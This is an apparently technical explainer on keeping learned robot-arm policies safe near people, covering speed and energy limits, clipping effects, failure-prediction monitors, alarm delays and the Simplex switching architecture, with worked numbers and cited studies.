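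The speed cap still gives the person time to pull away and makes the impact weaker. If the moving parts of the arm act like a mass of 3 kg, they carry 0.094 J of kinetic energy at 0.25 m/s. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) used a limit of 0.265 J for a hand that can move away and 0.014 J for one that might get trapped. By these values, the arm could safely bump a free hand, but its energy would be almost seven times the limit if it pinned the hand against the table.

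Römer and colleagues measured how often learned policies broke such limits. A robot arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a hand and brought a fork to the mouth of a printed face. Its speed, acceleration and jerk stayed within set limits, but without a filter that took people into account, the arm was in an unsafe state 56% of the time on average, and every run included at least one violation. The measure is strict because it counts moments when the arm could have hit someone too hard, even if it did not touch them. Still, limiting the arm's motion did not make these policies safe around people.

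A policy can also stop working without triggering a timeout. When a new 50-action chunk arrives six steps late, 44 usable actions remain. If the model crashes at that moment, the fast controller can keep executing those actions for 0.88 s, during which an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 22 cm. A frozen camera is worse because, if it keeps supplying the same image, the model continues to produce new plans on schedule and no timer on the commands will ever run out. Checking each image's capture time would catch this fault, unless the camera puts a new timestamp on an old image.

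### What clipping does to a learned policy

A limiter can also cause an error. Suppose a policy learned from demonstrations to move the gripper 12 mm per action for 20 actions and then close it around a cup 24 cm away. If a speed limit clips each action to 5 mm, the gripper moves only 10 cm before it closes, 14 cm short of the cup. The policy then receives an image of a closed gripper away from the cup. If its training data contained nothing similar, it has no demonstration to imitate, and its next actions are less reliable.

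Slowing down the whole sequence avoids this. The gripper takes 48 control steps to reach the cup instead of 20 and closes only when it gets there. Clipping each direction separately can also bend the path. If the policy commands 10 mm forward and 4 mm to the side, a limit of 5 mm in each direction leaves 5 mm forward and 4 mm to the side. This turns the movement by 17 degrees, whereas halving both distances would keep its direction.

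Römer and colleagues measured the effect with a stronger intervention than clipping. Their first filter, a common type called a control barrier function, steered the arm away from people. Their second kept the arm on its planned path and only slowed or stopped it. In the block-sorting task, the robot succeeded in 43% of runs with the first filter and 80% with the second. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the average success rate was 4% with the first filter and 69% with the second. It was 70% when the second filter calculated the path but never braked.

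The recorded paths support the explanation that unfamiliar positions caused the failures. The first filter often pushed the arm into places that the demonstrations had not covered, and the policy had trouble getting back. The tests did not include plain clipping, which changes a movement less than steering the arm away does. Designers therefore cannot use the 37-point difference in the sorting task to estimate how much a speed limit would reduce performance.

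*RAIL* (2024) found a similar conflict in simulated pick-and-place tasks. With a safety filter, a policy completed many more runs both safely and successfully, but took nearly twice as many steps. This suggests the filter and the policy often worked against each other.

Römer and colleagues also designed the policy to tolerate braking. It received camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its input was much the same whether the arm moved through a position slowly or quickly. This design would not work for a task that depends on speed, such as tossing an object into a bin.

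Designers can also train the policy with the restriction in place. Training-time real-time chunking does this for delay, and in simulation it outperformed the original method at delays of two steps or more. Designers could handle a speed limit similarly by slowing down the demonstrations before training. π0.7 already trains on demonstrations labeled by speed, so an operator can prompt it to move more slowly. The policy may still move too fast, so the arm still needs its limiter, but the limiter should intervene less often.

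### Checking what the policy is doing

Developers have added monitors that judge whether the policy's behaviour makes sense. One kind looks for unfamiliar input or movements. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes such a monitor as one that scores how far a run departs from successful ones and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. But unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. A new tablecloth may raise the score, while a hand on the table may not if hands often appeared in the demonstrations.

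Another kind checks whether successive plans agree. If one chunk moves the arm left around a box and the next moves it right, the policy may be failing. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a version that compares the overlapping parts of consecutive chunks and needs no training or labelled data. The check can raise a false alarm when both routes are good, and it misses a policy that steadily moves the arm toward the wrong object. Real-time chunking also weakens the check, because it forces the beginning of each new plan to match the old one. To use both, a designer would have to compare the plans before real-time chunking joins them.

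Learned failure predictors use the policy's internal activity. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains a small network to estimate the risk of failure from a VLA's hidden states, without changing the VLA. The threshold for the risk score varies during a run, because a score that is normal while the gripper searches for a cup may be a bad sign once the gripper should be holding one.

Developers can set this threshold from successful runs, using a method called conformal prediction. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains that this method keeps the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run at or below a level the developer chooses. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and it doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses.

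Even a low false-alarm rate can stop a robot many times a day. A robot that performs a 30-second task for eight hours completes 960 runs, so a 5% rate could cause 48 unnecessary stops. Reducing this to about one a day requires a rate of 0.1%, which takes at least 999 successful runs to establish. Those runs take more than eight hours of robot time, and the developer may have to repeat them after changing the task or the room.

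Some monitors are also designed to identify the type of failure, since a robot that has dropped a cup should respond differently from one that is pushing against a cupboard door. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested how accurately a monitor did this when its alarm first went off. On a real robot, it identified the right type in 54 to 57% of cases for tasks it had seen in training, but in only 13 to 22% for new tasks. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Little of what the monitor had learned about failure types therefore applied to new tasks, where a robot most needs the help.

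### How late the alarm comes

A correct alarm prevents harm only if it comes early enough. *Progress Probes P²* defines detection time as the average time until the alarm in the failed runs that the monitor detected. This can make a worse monitor look faster. Suppose one monitor detects five of ten failures after 1 s and misses the rest, while another detects the same five after 1 s and the other five after 5 s. The first monitor's average detection time is 1 s, and the second's is 3 s.

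Alarm delay is also more useful for safety when it is measured from the start of the failure rather than the start of the run. If a robot drops a cup 20 s into a run and the alarm sounds at 21 s, the delay is 1 s. *FailureSpot* compares the alarm time with the labelled start of the failure, but it gives both times as fractions of the run. A delay of 5% is 1.5 s in a 30-second task and 15 s in a five-minute one.

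A monitor that reads the VLA's hidden states can update its score only when the VLA processes a new image, which can take 0.64 s in the earlier mobile robot example. If the monitor waits for a second bad score to avoid a false alarm, the delay rises to 1.14 s. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 29 cm in that time. The hand in the earlier example was 50 cm away, so the monitor could still prevent contact, but only if it detected the mistake at the start of the movement.

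Reducing false alarms usually adds further delay. Suppose a risk score rises evenly from 0.2 to 1 in the two seconds after a failure begins. A threshold of 0.5 triggers the alarm after 0.75 s. Raising the threshold to 0.8 to reduce false alarms delays the trigger to 1.5 s.

These monitors also mostly predict whether the task will fail, not whether someone will get hurt. In the tests by Römer and colleagues, the policies without a safety filter completed the task in 79% of runs, and all of those runs broke the safety limits at some point. A monitor trained to treat successful runs as normal would accept such movements. Failure predictors are therefore better suited to detecting a dropped sock or a jammed drawer than a hand in the robot arm's path.

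### Simplex: switching while the backup can still recover

The Simplex architecture, which switches from a complex controller to a simpler, verified one when necessary, dates from the 1990s. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the use of machine learning in controllers has made the architecture more important.

The design depends on the set of recoverable states. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines these as the states from which the safety controller, if it takes over, will keep the machine within its limits from then on. A state can be safe but not recoverable. For example, an arm moving at 1 m/s toward a hand 10 cm away has not touched it yet but can no longer stop in time.

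An arm approaching a still hand must keep a gap of at least its stopping distance, which is 30 cm at 1 m/s with the reaction time and deceleration used above. If the hand may move, the separation formula for industrial robots adds the distance the person can cover.

The software that decides when to switch also has to allow for what may happen before its next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to do this, which is to multiply the fastest possible change of state by the time between checks and switch that much earlier. The table shows the gap at which the safety controller must take over if the arm moves at constant speed:

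| How the decision is made | At 0.25 m/s | At 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance check every 1 ms | 4 cm | 30 cm |
| Distance check once per plan, every 0.5 s | 16 cm | 80 cm |
| Learned monitor with a delay of 1.14 s | 32 cm | 1.44 m |

The last value exceeds the reach of many arms, so a learned monitor that slow could not protect a nearby person from a fast arm. Speed and acceleration limits help, even though they do not detect the hand, because they restrict how much the policy can change the situation between checks. The safety controller can then wait longer before it intervenes.

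The safety controller does not always stop the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground by rolling their wings level and pulling up. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s. If it needs one second to level its wings and then pulls up at 40 m/s², it loses about 335 m before it flies level. The takeover must start at least that far above the ground to avoid a crash, but starting it earlier would interrupt a pilot who can still recover.

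Returning control to the policy has its own timing rule. If the arm stops in front of a hand and the policy regains control immediately, the policy will probably command the same movement again, and the arm will jerk forward and stop repeatedly. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) sets a dwell time, a minimum period during which the safety controller stays in charge so that the system can settle. The hand may still be there when that period ends, so the decision software also has to check that the path is clear.

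*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check the backup controller's commands while the system is running, so that developers do not have to verify the controller in advance. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. Römer and colleagues' path-keeping filter similarly checks, before the arm continues, that the arm could still stop safely afterwards. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stop that passed. Each check takes about 0.2 ms, so the filter can run far more often than the policy plans.

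### When the backup is wrong too

The proof that a Simplex system is safe relies on measurements of the machine and its surroundings. If the gripper blocks the camera's view of a hand, the policy plans a path through the hand and the decision software calculates that the way is clear, so the safety controller never takes over, even though it could stop the arm. Uber's test car had a related problem because its emergency response depended on the same perception software that had failed to predict the pedestrian's path.

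Römer and colleagues assume that the system measures the position of every moving object to within a fixed error. The filter can easily correct for an error of 3 cm by treating a hand as 3 cm closer than measured. It can't do this for a hand that the software doesn't detect, because there is no measured position to correct.

The model of the machine can also be wrong. Suppose the arm picks up a heavy pan that halves its deceleration to 1.25 m/s², but the decision software still uses the old value. At 1 m/s, the safety controller takes over when the arm is 30 cm from the hand, but the arm now needs 50 cm to stop, so it hits the hand at about 0.7 m/s. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the general point that simple switching rules take little computing time but are only as reliable as the calculations behind them.

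The controllers may also share a computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An operating system freeze can disable the policy, the decision software and the safety controller together. A separate watchdog could then stop the arm, as long as the arm is safe without power.

Some hazards are also hard to express as a distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that estimates safety from camera images and overrides the policy when necessary. In tests, it did not interrupt a good policy unnecessarily. But the filter is trained on data, so, like the policy, it can fail in unfamiliar situations.

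A separate laser scanner would not depend on the shared camera or need training. It works well where people should stay away from the robot, but it would stop the arm whenever someone handed it a block. To allow a handover, the monitor has to detect whether the hand is free to move or could get trapped. With the 3 kg arm and the energy limits from the earlier example, the gripper may touch a free hand at 0.42 m/s but a trapped one at only about 0.1 m/s. A monitor that cannot distinguish the two cases has to enforce the lower speed.
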